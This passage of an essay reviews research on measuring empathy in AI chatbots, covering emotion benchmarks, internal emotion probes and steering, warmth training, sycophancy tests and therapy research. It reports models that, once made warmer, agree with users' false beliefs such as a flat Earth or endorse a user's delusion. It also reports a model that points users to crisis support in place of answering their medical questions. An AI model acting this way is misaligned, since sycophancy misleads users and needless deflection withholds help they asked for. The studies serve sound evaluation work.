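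These rules put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because it tended to offer structured advice and lists of options. In English, it ranked last for matching the user's emotional tone and for natural expression, but second for helping users manage their emotions. Its low overall rating therefore seems to reflect its style at least as much as any failure to understand.

One part of the judging comes closer to measuring understanding. An invented user prepares an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The rubric gives a higher score to a reply that points out this contrast than to one that says she must be sad. Noticing the contrast is evidence of careful reading, and it's a better standard than counting sympathetic phrases. But the score still measures whether an interpretation is plausible,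 because an invented user can't say whether the birthday reminder was what hurt her.

### Does training produce imitation?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its replies. Lv and colleagues suggest that this may lead the model to imitate emotional language without integrating that language with reasoning about emotions. They call this "stochastic empathy".

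The idea is plausible, but FACET doesn't test it. The researchers compared different companies' finished products, which differ in size, data and intended style as well as in training. Testing the idea would require versions of one model that differ only in this kind of training.

The results also fit the claim less well than they first appear to. A model that had learned to imitate sympathy should write moving replies despite recognising emotions poorly. Kimi K2 resembles that description, but GPT-5 recognised emotions relatively well and wrote replies that the judge found stiff, which looks more like a failure to express what it had recognised. Replies with stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" tended to get lower ratings, but the judge was told to penalise these phrases, so the ratings aren't independent evidence that the phrases are hollow.

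### What other benchmarks score

Lv and colleagues also describe several other tests of models' emotional intelligence. The format of a test largely determines whether a model can gain marks for style:

| Test | What the model does | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| EmoBench | Identifies emotions and their causes in written scenarios, then chooses the best response to a dilemma | Inference and knowledge of good responses, but not writing style |
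| EICAP-Bench | Tracks emotions through a conversation and chooses responses from a list | Inference and knowledge of good responses, but not writing style |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Plays a part in a long conversation, such as a relationship conflict or workplace mediation | Both inference and style |
| FACET, items with a right answer | Chooses an emotion, a risk level or a tactful response | Inference and social knowledge, but not writing style |
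| FACET, replies | Writes to an invented user | Both, with a heavy emphasis on style |

*HEART*, which compares the next message in a support conversation, also scores both, although its separate mark for attunement is closer to inference.

High scores on EQ-Bench 3 and EmoBench therefore mean different things, and a developer who reports either as "emotional intelligence" encourages the jingle fallacy of treating two things as the same because they share a name. Newer models may well recognise hidden emotions better than the 2025 models in the FACET table, but the test would still measure the same thing.

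### When there is no right answer

A multiple-choice test rewards a model for settling on one answer. With the laid-off user, it might be wiser to keep both relief and exhaustion in mind until she says more. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly models commit to an interpretation when a situation is ambiguous.

They used 604 short, model-written stories about a puzzling encounter. In one, Alex offers the narrator a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. He might be keen and shy, or he might have asked out of politeness. A simulated user told each story to eight models and asked for as many plausible explanations as possible. The user then asked three more times what the model thought, the last time adding that they needed a clear answer, but never gave any new facts about the encounter. Another model labelled how confidently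 each explanation was put forward:

| Request | "Possible" | "Likely" | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| "What do you think?" | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Asked again | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Asked for a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that models can become more committed without new evidence, but these figures only partly support that. The big change came with the second request, when the user stopped asking for a list and asked for an opinion, which naturally calls for a preference. The models then became more tentative before becoming firmer again, and they were highly certain no more often at the end than at the start. A better comparison is between the final request after the conversation and the same request made without it, and the researchers report that models were more certain after the conversation.

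The models also differed widely. Of DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations in response to the final request, 18% were highly certain, rising to 27% if the user had earlier described symptoms of social anxiety. For Llama 3.3 70B, both figures were below 1%.

The content of the explanations changed more clearly than the certainty. The researchers scored each one by whether it was good news for the user and how firmly the model endorsed it:

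score = average of (direction × confidence)

Direction is 1 for a reading favourable to the user, −1 for an unfavourable one and 0 for a neutral one. Confidence is 1/3 for "possible", 2/3 for "likely" and 1 for highly certain. For example, a model might say Alex probably likes the user, but may have felt obliged to ask or may have been distracted. If a judge counts these readings as favourable, unfavourable and neutral respectively, the score is (2/3 − 1/3 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 11%.

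The average score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% over the conversation, and from 5.2% to 23.4% for users who had described social anxiety. The models also acknowledged the user's feelings in almost none of their first replies but in about two-thirds of their last. They may have recognised that the user was worried and been trying to help. But Alex behaved the same way throughout, so the user's distress justified kinder replies but not a more favourable view of his motives.

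These users were simulated, and several of the models were small or old, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. But the study shows that a model can respond appropriately to one person's feelings while becoming less careful about another's.

### The same story with a different user

A model's reading of an emotion can also change with what it is told about the writer. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) took 300 accounts from a collection in which people had described their own emotional experiences and reported the emotion. Unlike in most tests in this section, the correct answers therefore came from the people who had felt the emotions. The researchers hid any emotion words that gave away the answer and told four models the user's supposed age, gender and cultural background. They used 315 combinations, some of which left out one or more of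 these details.

(They call predicting the emotion "affective empathy" and replying to it "cognitive empathy". Most psychologists would call the prediction cognitive, so a reader who compares studies by these labels could easily match the wrong results.)

The models named the right emotion only 12% to 18% of the time. They could answer with any word, so many of the answers marked wrong were probably synonyms of the right one. But Malik and colleagues also found substantial errors when they compared the intensity of the basic emotions that the words convey.

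The user's stated background changed the predictions, but usually not by much. Telling Llama 3 70B that the user came from a Confucian culture lowered the anger it predicted by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it that the user was a woman raised predicted anger by 0.007 when that was the only detail, but lowered it by 0.006 when age and culture were also given. Individual predictions could have changed by more than these averages. The replies also changed, and "filial" and "piety" were among the words most typical of Llama's replies to users described as Confucian.

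Some of the shifts, such as stronger emotions in younger people, resembled findings about real groups, while others didn't. For example, anger was highest in African-Islamic countries in the survey data that Malik and colleagues used for comparison, but the models' predictions did not reflect this.

Knowing someone's background could in principle help a model guess what they feel, although Li and colleagues found that true details made almost no practical difference. In this experiment, the researchers attached many different backgrounds to each account. These didn't change what the writer had felt, so a model that changed its answer to suit the background could become more accurate only by luck.

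## Experiments on models' internal states and on added warmth

When a chatbot's reply misses what a user feels, the model may have failed to detect the feeling, or detected it but not used it. To find out which, some researchers look for traces of the user's emotion in the model's internal calculations. Others train a model to sound warmer and measure what else changes. These effects of added warmth are hard to identify by comparing different companies' products.

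### Reading emotion from inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about the text from these numbers. To predict emotions, the probe learns a set of weights for each emotion e:

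score for emotion e = b(e) + w(e, 1) × h(1) + w(e, 2) × h(2) + … + w(e, n) × h(n)

Here h(1) to h(n) are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are the weights and b(e) is a constant. The probe picks the emotion with the highest score, and the researchers test it on texts they did not use to train it. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the emotion itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

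Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and averaged the hidden states over each description. The best probe read layer 11 of the model:

| Method | Emotions identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
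| Probe on the model's input, before any layer | 54.5% |
| Classifier using only weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe and word counts both did far better than guessing. Classifying a description that begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion" as "afraid" takes no understanding of context. So only the nine-point gap between the last two rows is evidence that the model adds something, and that gap varies by pair of emotions. The probe separated "devastated" from "sad" 75.5% of the time, against 66.7% for word counts, but it was no better than word counts at separating "afraid" from "terrified".

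Another description, labelled "sad", comes from someone who has just been laid off and needs the paycheck. A probe that learned to associate layoffs with sadness would usually be right, but it would be wrong about the relieved user in the invented case. Decoding accuracy can therefore be largely normative accuracy, meaning accuracy about how people usually feel in a given situation. Identical messages also produce identical hidden states, so no probe could distinguish a relieved user from a grieving one who sent the same words.

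### From the message to the reply

Bollepally and colleagues also had the model reply to 200 other messages and recorded its *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Emotion-related tokens in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention as the message's other tokens. But the whole message received only 5.8% of the attention. Most of the rest went to instructions, formatting and a marker that opens the text. The researchers identified the emotion-related tokens by their layer-11 hidden states, so the list isn't independent of the model. A token can also receive a lot of attention without having much effect on the reply.

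To compare messages with replies, they calculated a direction for each emotion:

direction for emotion e = average hidden state for descriptions of e − average hidden state for all descriptions

The researchers then measured how closely the average hidden state of each message and reply aligned with the direction for the user's emotion, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. Alignment averaged 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, and it fell from message to reply in 77% of cases. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), and rose slightly for "grateful".

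The drop for anger doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of the anger it had noticed. A good reply to an angry person need not be angry, whereas a good reply to a grateful person may well share the gratitude. The researchers also told the model that it was a medical assistant and should write one or two sentences, which probably encouraged a calm tone. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could reflect appropriate calm or a general preference for positive language, but they can't tell which because nobody rated the replies.

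(They call representing the user's emotion "cognitive empathy" and generating a suitable reply "affective empathy". Malik and colleagues use the same two labels the other way round.)

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the researchers did not test for this by altering the hidden states to see whether the replies changed. The results from this one model may also not apply to the much larger models that most people talk to.

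### Larger models and direct interventions

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports emotion directions that generalise more widely, across eight datasets in five languages. The researchers could also change the emotion a model internally represented for a text while preserving the text's meaning.

In *TEMPER* (2026), researchers rewrote quantitative problems in emotional language, and a probe could tell the emotional versions from the others almost perfectly in four models. But recognising that a text is emotional is much easier than identifying the emotion its writer feels, so the score isn't comparable with Bollepally and colleagues' 63.6%.

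The most detailed study of a large model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, then used the model's hidden states on those stories to calculate a direction, or "emotion vector", for each emotion. The vectors were also active on messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning and who didn't know what to do with the dog's things.

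In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who felt great because they had taken Tylenol and their pain was gone. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. Word counts could hardly explain the difference, so this is good evidence that the vectors respond to meaning. But the researchers interpret the vector's activity as the model's assessment of the situation, not of the speaker's feelings, which the user had described as great. A researcher who treated every active vector as an inference about the user would misread this one.

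The team did find distinct representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other person's. They also trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions, and it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases. This result may not carry over to users who only hint at what they feel, because each scenario began with a description of the character's emotional state, which gave the model the answer. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most contained little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

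The researchers compared the vectors at the end of a user's message with those just before the model's reply. The "loving" vector rose between these two points in all eight scenarios, which included being fired after fifteen years, having to write a boring sales report and learning that honey never spoils. The model seems to prepare a caring reply whatever the user feels, which fits the templates that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in chatbots' wording.

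Sofroniew and colleagues then added a vector to the model's hidden states as it wrote, a technique called *steering*. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model explained why coincidences can look like predictions and said the fear was real and worth addressing. With the "loving" vector added, the model also responded to the fear but endorsed the delusion, telling the user not to fear their "gift" and to paint sunrises and mended hearts.

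### Training models to sound warmer

A company that wants a warmer chatbot is more likely to retrain it than to steer it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else such training changes. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

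To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers measured how much more likely the models' responses were to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers put factual questions to each model before and after training. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the test. After warmth training, errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question:

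| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The last two rows come from a separate analysis in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. So a false belief added about 4 points to the existing gap, and most of the warm models' extra errors in that row were not due to agreeing with the user.

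The result for sadness is the most worrying for emotional support. In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry to hear they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Several checks support the view that warmth itself was responsible:

- *General ability:* The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
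- *Length:* Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- *Cold training:* The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.
- *Instructions:* Telling three models to be warm, without retraining them, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

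The cold models are the most persuasive check because they had the same kind of training on the same conversations. The comparison is imperfect, since cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

A preprint of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included only two cold models. The final title is more cautious, with "can reduce" in place of "makes". It also no longer mentions empathy, which is an improvement because the researchers changed the models' style and did not test whether the models understood anyone.

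### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data may have caused these declines. They trained three small models, with about 8 billion parameters each, on a larger set of conversations from the same source. One version of each model was trained on warm rewrites of the replies and another on the original replies.

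Averaged over the three models and their tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after warm training and by 6.3 points after training on the original replies. Each version was less accurate than the other in four of the nine comparisons, and they tied in one. There is no sign that warmth itself made these models less factually accurate.

The warm models did lose accuracy, so this isn't a failed replication, and the dispute is about the cause. But if the conversations themselves caused the loss, Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models should have lost accuracy too, and they mostly didn't. Both results may be right, because the cold models were all versions of larger models, while Shi and colleagues retrained only small ones, which may lose knowledge more easily whatever they are trained on. Training a large model on the original replies would help to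 settle this.

Shi and colleagues then used 4,803 training examples that more closely resembled the tests. With this data, warm training lowered scores on the same three factual tests by at most 3 points, so a loss of factual accuracy doesn't seem inevitable. But scores still fell on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. They dropped from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Models trained to be warm only in emotional conversations, and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. The test has only 125 questions, and these models had also seen examples of firm disagreement, so warmth may not explain the whole difference.

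Emotional messages can make a model less accurate even without warmth training. When the researchers added expressions of emotion to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question. Such a reply expresses concern but misjudges what the person needs.

### Agreement that feels like understanding

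*Sycophancy* is a problem for evaluating empathy because people can mistake agreement for understanding. Suppose the laid-off user had also written that her manager had spent months planning to humiliate her. One reply says, "You feel humiliated, and he obviously planned it." Another says, "You feel humiliated, though I can't tell from this whether he meant it." Both replies infer the same feeling, so their empathic accuracy is the same. But she may feel better understood by the first because it takes her side. It would then score higher on a rating of how heard she feels, even though nobody has checked its claim about the manager.

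Warmth may also make people less likely to notice such claims. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warmer. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when they explained their decisions. The questions weren't about feelings, but a recipient who accepts wrong facts from a warm chatbot might also accept a wrong account of their own motives.

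*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy separately from how a model treats the user's feelings. A simulated user talks to a model over ten turns, pressing for agreement or sharing something personal, and a model judge scores the conversation twice. The sycophancy score depends on whether the model's claims, praise and advice follow the evidence. The "calibrated validation" score depends on whether the model acknowledges what the user shared, describes it accurately and respects their choices. As a "strip test" for this second score, the judge checks whether the reply would still address that particular user without its warm words.

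With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed 26% to 64% of the scenarios testing sycophancy, but seven of them failed at most 5.5% of those testing validation. An evaluation that checked only whether models acknowledged people's feelings would have given those seven excellent marks and missed how often they were sycophantic.

The researchers also tried telling the models to put factual accuracy first, and, for four of them, instructions written to do well on both scores:

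| Model | Instructions | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the last set of instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so those instructions may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result is evidence that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming cold. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar result. After repeated challenges, a model instructed to be objective still had 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. But on a separate test, a judge still found validation in about half of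 the objective version's replies.

One rule in *FIGS* comes close to empathic accuracy. It requires a model to represent the user's account without inventing or exaggerating anything, so calling a frustrated user "traumatized" breaks it. On average, models broke this rule in 2% of the validation scenarios with ordinary instructions and in 15% when told to put accuracy first, even though the latter instructions made them more careful about facts. Factual reliability is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well a model understands people.

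The rule still doesn't test empathic accuracy, because the judge compares the reply with what the user wrote, and a simulated user has no feelings to report. The judge agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other, but the human labelers were also outside observers.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured whether warmth training changes empathic accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers to factual questions. Shi and colleagues scored empathy, using two model judges and four smaller scoring models they trained for the purpose. The warm models scored higher than both the originals and the selectively warm models in 17 of 18 comparisons. But nobody compared the replies with users' own reports, and Shi and colleagues want future work to check whether their scoring models detect appropriate emotional understanding or only surface warmth.

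Warm training could make a model's replies more or less accurate about users' feelings. It might make "you must be grieving" the automatic response to any layoff, which would lower accuracy with users who feel something else. It might also lead a model to mention feelings that it had previously detected but left out of its replies. The rise in factual errors when users are sad is a reason to suspect harm, but a model that gives a wrong answer about the shape of the Earth can still correctly identify that the user is lonely.

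## Whether accurate understanding helps people

Suppose the laid-off user in the invented case reads the warm reply, feels less alone and has a better week. She may not mind that it was wrong about her grief. If feeling understood is what helps people, recipients' ratings of perceived empathy measure the right thing, and a test of empathic accuracy measures something that hardly matters to them. The psychologist Carl Rogers similarly proposed in 1957 that the results of therapy depend on how the client perceives the therapist, including how empathic the therapist seems.

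### Empathy and the results of therapy

*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) combined 57 studies that tested Rogers's idea, covering 3,599 clients. Each study measured the therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy, such as the change in the client's symptoms or the client's satisfaction. The average correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.34), so empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes.

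The correlation depended on how the studies measured empathy:

| Measure of empathy | Studies | Correlation with outcome | Above-average outcome when empathy is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 38 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Observer's rating | 27 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Therapist's own rating | 11 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | 0.08 | 53% |

The last column converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, with 50% meaning no relation. All three kinds of rating predicted outcome, but accuracy did not do so significantly, and clients' ratings predicted outcome significantly better than accuracy did. Elliott and colleagues tell therapists that there is no evidence that accurately predicting clients' views of themselves or their problems is effective. At face value, this strongly supports the objection.

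However, five studies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If each had about 61 clients, the average for the meta-analysis, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 would be roughly −0.03 to 0.19. The true correlation could therefore be zero or nearly as high as the one for therapists' own ratings.

The way the five studies measured understanding is a bigger problem. In studies of this kind, therapists typically fill in a personality questionnaire or a list of symptoms as they think the client would, and researchers compare the two sets of answers. Cronbach criticised this design in the 1950s because its scores mix understanding of an individual with other things. Elliott and colleagues call Ickes's procedure promising but time-consuming, and note that nobody had yet used it in a study of therapy outcomes. The 0.08 is therefore weak evidence about whether clients benefit when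 their therapist grasps what they are feeling as they talk.

A later study came closer to measuring that. Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, followed 93 clients and 62 therapists at a university. Clients reported their symptoms before each session. After the session, they rated the positive and negative emotions they had felt during it, and their therapists estimated those emotions. The therapists tracked changes in their clients' emotions, more accurately for negative emotions than for positive ones. When therapists misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms at the next session.

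This is some evidence that accuracy helps, and the misjudgement came before the symptoms. But a client who is getting worse may also be harder to read, so the misjudgement may not have caused the symptoms. The therapists typically overestimated negative emotions and underestimated positive ones, much as the warm reply responds to presumed grief and leaves out relief.

### What clients' ratings contain

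Clients' ratings also have problems as evidence that feeling understood helps. A client may rate the therapist more kindly because they are recovering. Elliott and colleagues accept that correlations can't show which causes which. The obvious experiment would randomly assign some clients to unempathic therapists, which they consider unethical.

The ratings also aren't specific to understanding. An early review of more than 20 studies, which Elliott and colleagues cite, found that clients' ratings of empathy correlated with their ratings of the therapist's genuineness (0.62) and positive regard for them (0.53). A client who likes the therapist may give high ratings for everything. If so, the 0.32 partly reflects the benefit of a good relationship, which could include being understood, being liked and trusting the therapist.

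Observers' ratings avoid some of this, because the person who rates the therapist isn't the person who reports feeling better. Their correlation with outcome was 0.25, not significantly lower than that of clients' ratings. In the older studies, trained observers typically listened to two to five minutes of a recorded session and judged whether the therapist's response took away from what the client had said, matched it or carried it further.

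Unlike onlookers who rate a chatbot's single reply, these observers could hear how the client reacted. Elliott and colleagues describe a client, Mark, who came to therapy in a panic and said he worried that he was falling apart. The therapist suggested that it was as if he didn't know himself any more, and he answered, "Yes! That's it." Anyone who heard that answer would know the guess was right. So accuracy may account for part of what clients and observers rate as empathy in therapy, even though questionnaire measures of accuracy predict outcome poorly. The evidence for this link is thin, since an older study found only a low correlation between accuracy measures and clients' ratings.

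The therapy research gives even less support to counting empathic phrases. Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, looked at responses in which therapists reflect back or share their understanding of what a client has communicated. They found that these reflections, as opposed to therapist empathy, are not inherently effective, and that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. A chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily help people by paraphrasing in nearly every reply, as the models in the Gueorguieva study did.

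### Accuracy between partners

Research on couples has used Ickes's procedure much more. A meta-analysis of 21 such studies, with 2,739 participants, found a correlation of 0.13 between empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction, meaning that accuracy accounted for less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation was 0.17 for accuracy about negative emotions and 0.07 for positive ones, though the result for positive emotions could have been due to chance. Accuracy seems to matter more when a partner is unhappy, and people who ask a chatbot for support are often unhappy too.

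Accurate understanding was linked about as strongly to the satisfaction of the partner who did the guessing as to that of the partner being understood. If the benefit came only from being understood, the link should have been stronger for the partner being understood. Another possible explanation is that happy couples pay more attention to each other.

Cohen and colleagues compared accuracy with the impression that a partner was *trying* to understand. Each of their 156 couples discussed two recent incidents in which one partner had upset the other. Both partners then watched video of six of the most emotional half-minutes, rated their own and each other's feelings, and said how much the other had been trying to understand them.

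Women's satisfaction was more closely linked to this impression of effort than to how accurately their partners read their negative feelings, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The men's results fit the objection less well. In the analysis of negative feelings, men were more satisfied when their partners read those feelings accurately, but their impression of their partners' effort was not significantly linked to their satisfaction. Accuracy about women's negative feelings was also still linked to the women's satisfaction after the analysis controlled for perceived effort. The study is good evidence that the impression of effort matters, but not that accuracy is irrelevant once people have that impression.

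### When inaccuracy protects people

People may sometimes be better off misreading each other. In an experiment published in 1995, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone had dating couples rate and discuss pictures of people of the opposite sex whom they might later meet for a date. The partners then watched a recording of the discussion and inferred each other's thoughts and feelings. People were least accurate when they were close to their partner, felt insecure about the relationship and had been discussing highly attractive people. Each factor lowered accuracy further, apparently by making the situation more threatening.

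Less accurate understanding may have helped insecure couples in research described by Cohen and colleagues. Those who read each other less accurately were more likely to be together several months later. In another study they describe, spouses who accurately inferred thoughts that threatened the relationship felt less close afterwards. But staying together isn't always a good result, and some of the insecure partners may have had good reason to feel insecure.

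Not everyone becomes less accurate under threat. For *Attachment and the Management of Empathic Accuracy in Relationship-Threatening Situations* (2011), Simpson, Kim and colleagues asked 95 married couples to discuss a major or minor problem involving jealousy or intimacy. People who worried a lot about being abandoned were more accurate than others when discussing a major intimacy problem. People who were uncomfortable with closeness were less accurate whatever the couple discussed.

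Studies haven't consistently found harm from accuracy either. *The Manageability of Empathic (In)accuracy During Couples' Conflict* tested whether people who accurately inferred a partner's threatening thoughts or feelings felt less close or were in a worse mood afterward, and found no such effect. When the feelings weren't threatening, men who read them accurately felt closer to their partners, and women who did so were in a better mood.

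In these experiments, the danger is to the perceiver, who may discover something unwelcome about a partner. A chatbot that infers a user's relief has no relationship to lose, and the user already knows how she feels or is close to knowing, so this research is not an argument against accurate chatbots.

Hearing an accurate inference can still hurt. The laid-off user might find "ashamed" painful to read, even if it is the right word. But a good listener can understand something without saying it. Elliott and colleagues warn that fragile clients may find the usual expressions of empathy too intrusive, and advise therapists to keep more distance when a client wants it. A therapist has to understand the client accurately to know when the client wants that distance.

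### When a misreading is costly

An average over many clients can also hide the ones for whom accuracy matters most. Suppose that accuracy has a strong correlation with outcome, 0.5, for one client in ten and none for the other nine. If the two groups are otherwise alike in their average scores and spread:

overall correlation = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05

A researcher would need about 3,100 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, which is most of the number included in the meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues. Their figure of 0.08 is therefore equally compatible with accuracy being vital to a minority of clients and with it not mattering to anyone. So the case for accuracy has to rest on the effects of a misreading.

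The most serious example is hidden suicidal intent. A man who is thinking about killing himself might tell a chatbot only that he is worn out. A gentle reply about rest could make him feel cared for, and he might rate it highly partly because it didn't ask anything difficult. Evaluators could accurately learn his impression of the reply from that rating, but not whether he was safe.

Checking the chatbot's inference against his own report might not reveal the mistake, because he could hide the same thing from a researcher. This is the problem of guarded reports again, but here it could be fatal. An evaluator would need other information, such as what he said later when someone asked him directly. A chatbot also can't reliably detect what a person has left out altogether, so it would do better to ask than to guess more confidently.

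Medical decisions offer less extreme cases. Suppose a patient keeps postponing an operation because she is afraid of not waking up from the anaesthetic, and a kind reply assures her that the pain will be manageable. She may feel that her worries were taken seriously and still postpone the operation. The reply addressed the wrong fear and missed the chance to discuss the one that was stopping her.

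Mark's therapy shows that a client can feel understood while the therapist misses something important. From early on, his therapist's replies made him feel understood, and he became less agitated. During the first few sessions he also said repeatedly that he suspected his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his problems. The therapist didn't usually focus on the past and missed the significance of this. Elliott and colleagues say her lack of understanding effectively closed off the subject. When she eventually took it up, he became aware of how neglected he had felt as a child. His anxiety decreased over the following sessions.

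If Mark had rated the therapist's empathy after the first session, he might well have given a high score. The therapist would have deserved it, because he was right about Mark's panic and wrong only about what Mark thought lay behind it. Elliott and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how empathy works, so it can't show how often therapists make such mistakes or how much this one mattered. But the therapist could correct the mistake because Mark kept coming back and raising the subject. Somebody who sends one message to a chatbot and gets a comforting reply to the wrong problem may not try again.

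There is also some evidence that accurate understanding leads to better help. *The Manageability of Empathic (In)accuracy* cites research in which people who understood their partners more accurately gave them better support. The paper suggests that they recognised their partners' needs better and so could offer more welcome support. If that is how accuracy helps, it should help most when people need different things, and make little difference when almost any kind words would do.

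### Which uses need which

This suggests choosing the measure according to what the person needs. Somebody who wants company late at night or a kind word after a bad day may need only to feel supported, and a slightly wrong guess about their mood does them little harm. In Raveendhran and Foulk's first experiment, people were less anxious when they believed their supporter was an AI, and that relief was worth having even though the message was no more accurate.

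For uses like these, how supported the recipient feels is a sensible main measure. The objection doesn't justify relying on onlookers' ratings of single replies, because onlookers aren't the people the reply is meant to comfort. Observers' ratings did predict therapy outcomes, but those observers heard conversations in which the client could respond. Evaluators who use recipients' ratings also need some safeguard against sycophancy.

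Accuracy matters much more when somebody will act on what they infer about a person. A crisis service has to decide how urgently a person needs help, a clinic has to work out which worry is keeping a patient from treatment, and a therapist has to choose what to explore next. Warmth can't make up for a wrong decision, but it still matters in all three cases because people who feel judged or dismissed may stop sharing the information needed to understand them.

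One conversation can involve both kinds of use. The chatbot's mistaken belief that the laid-off user is grieving may do no harm if she thanks it for its kindness and asks for nothing else. But if she later asks whether to accept her employer's offer to take her back, the mistake could lead the chatbot to encourage her to return to a job she was relieved to lose.

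## How to test for understanding and warmth separately

An evaluator who needs both measures can collect them from the same people. The six steps below start with a private record of what each target felt, which is later used to judge the model's guesses and its replies. Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but no study appears to have combined them all. The results below for the laid-off user and the people compared with her are invented.

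### Step 1: Record what the target felt

Each target writes a message about something that really happened to them. Before seeing any reply, they privately record what they felt and how strongly, why they felt it, and what they hoped to get from writing. They record this first because a reply such as "you must be grieving" might persuade them that they were.

The laid-off user would list relief, shame and worry about money. She might add that she had dreaded going to work for months and that she wanted to tell somebody who wouldn't be shocked.

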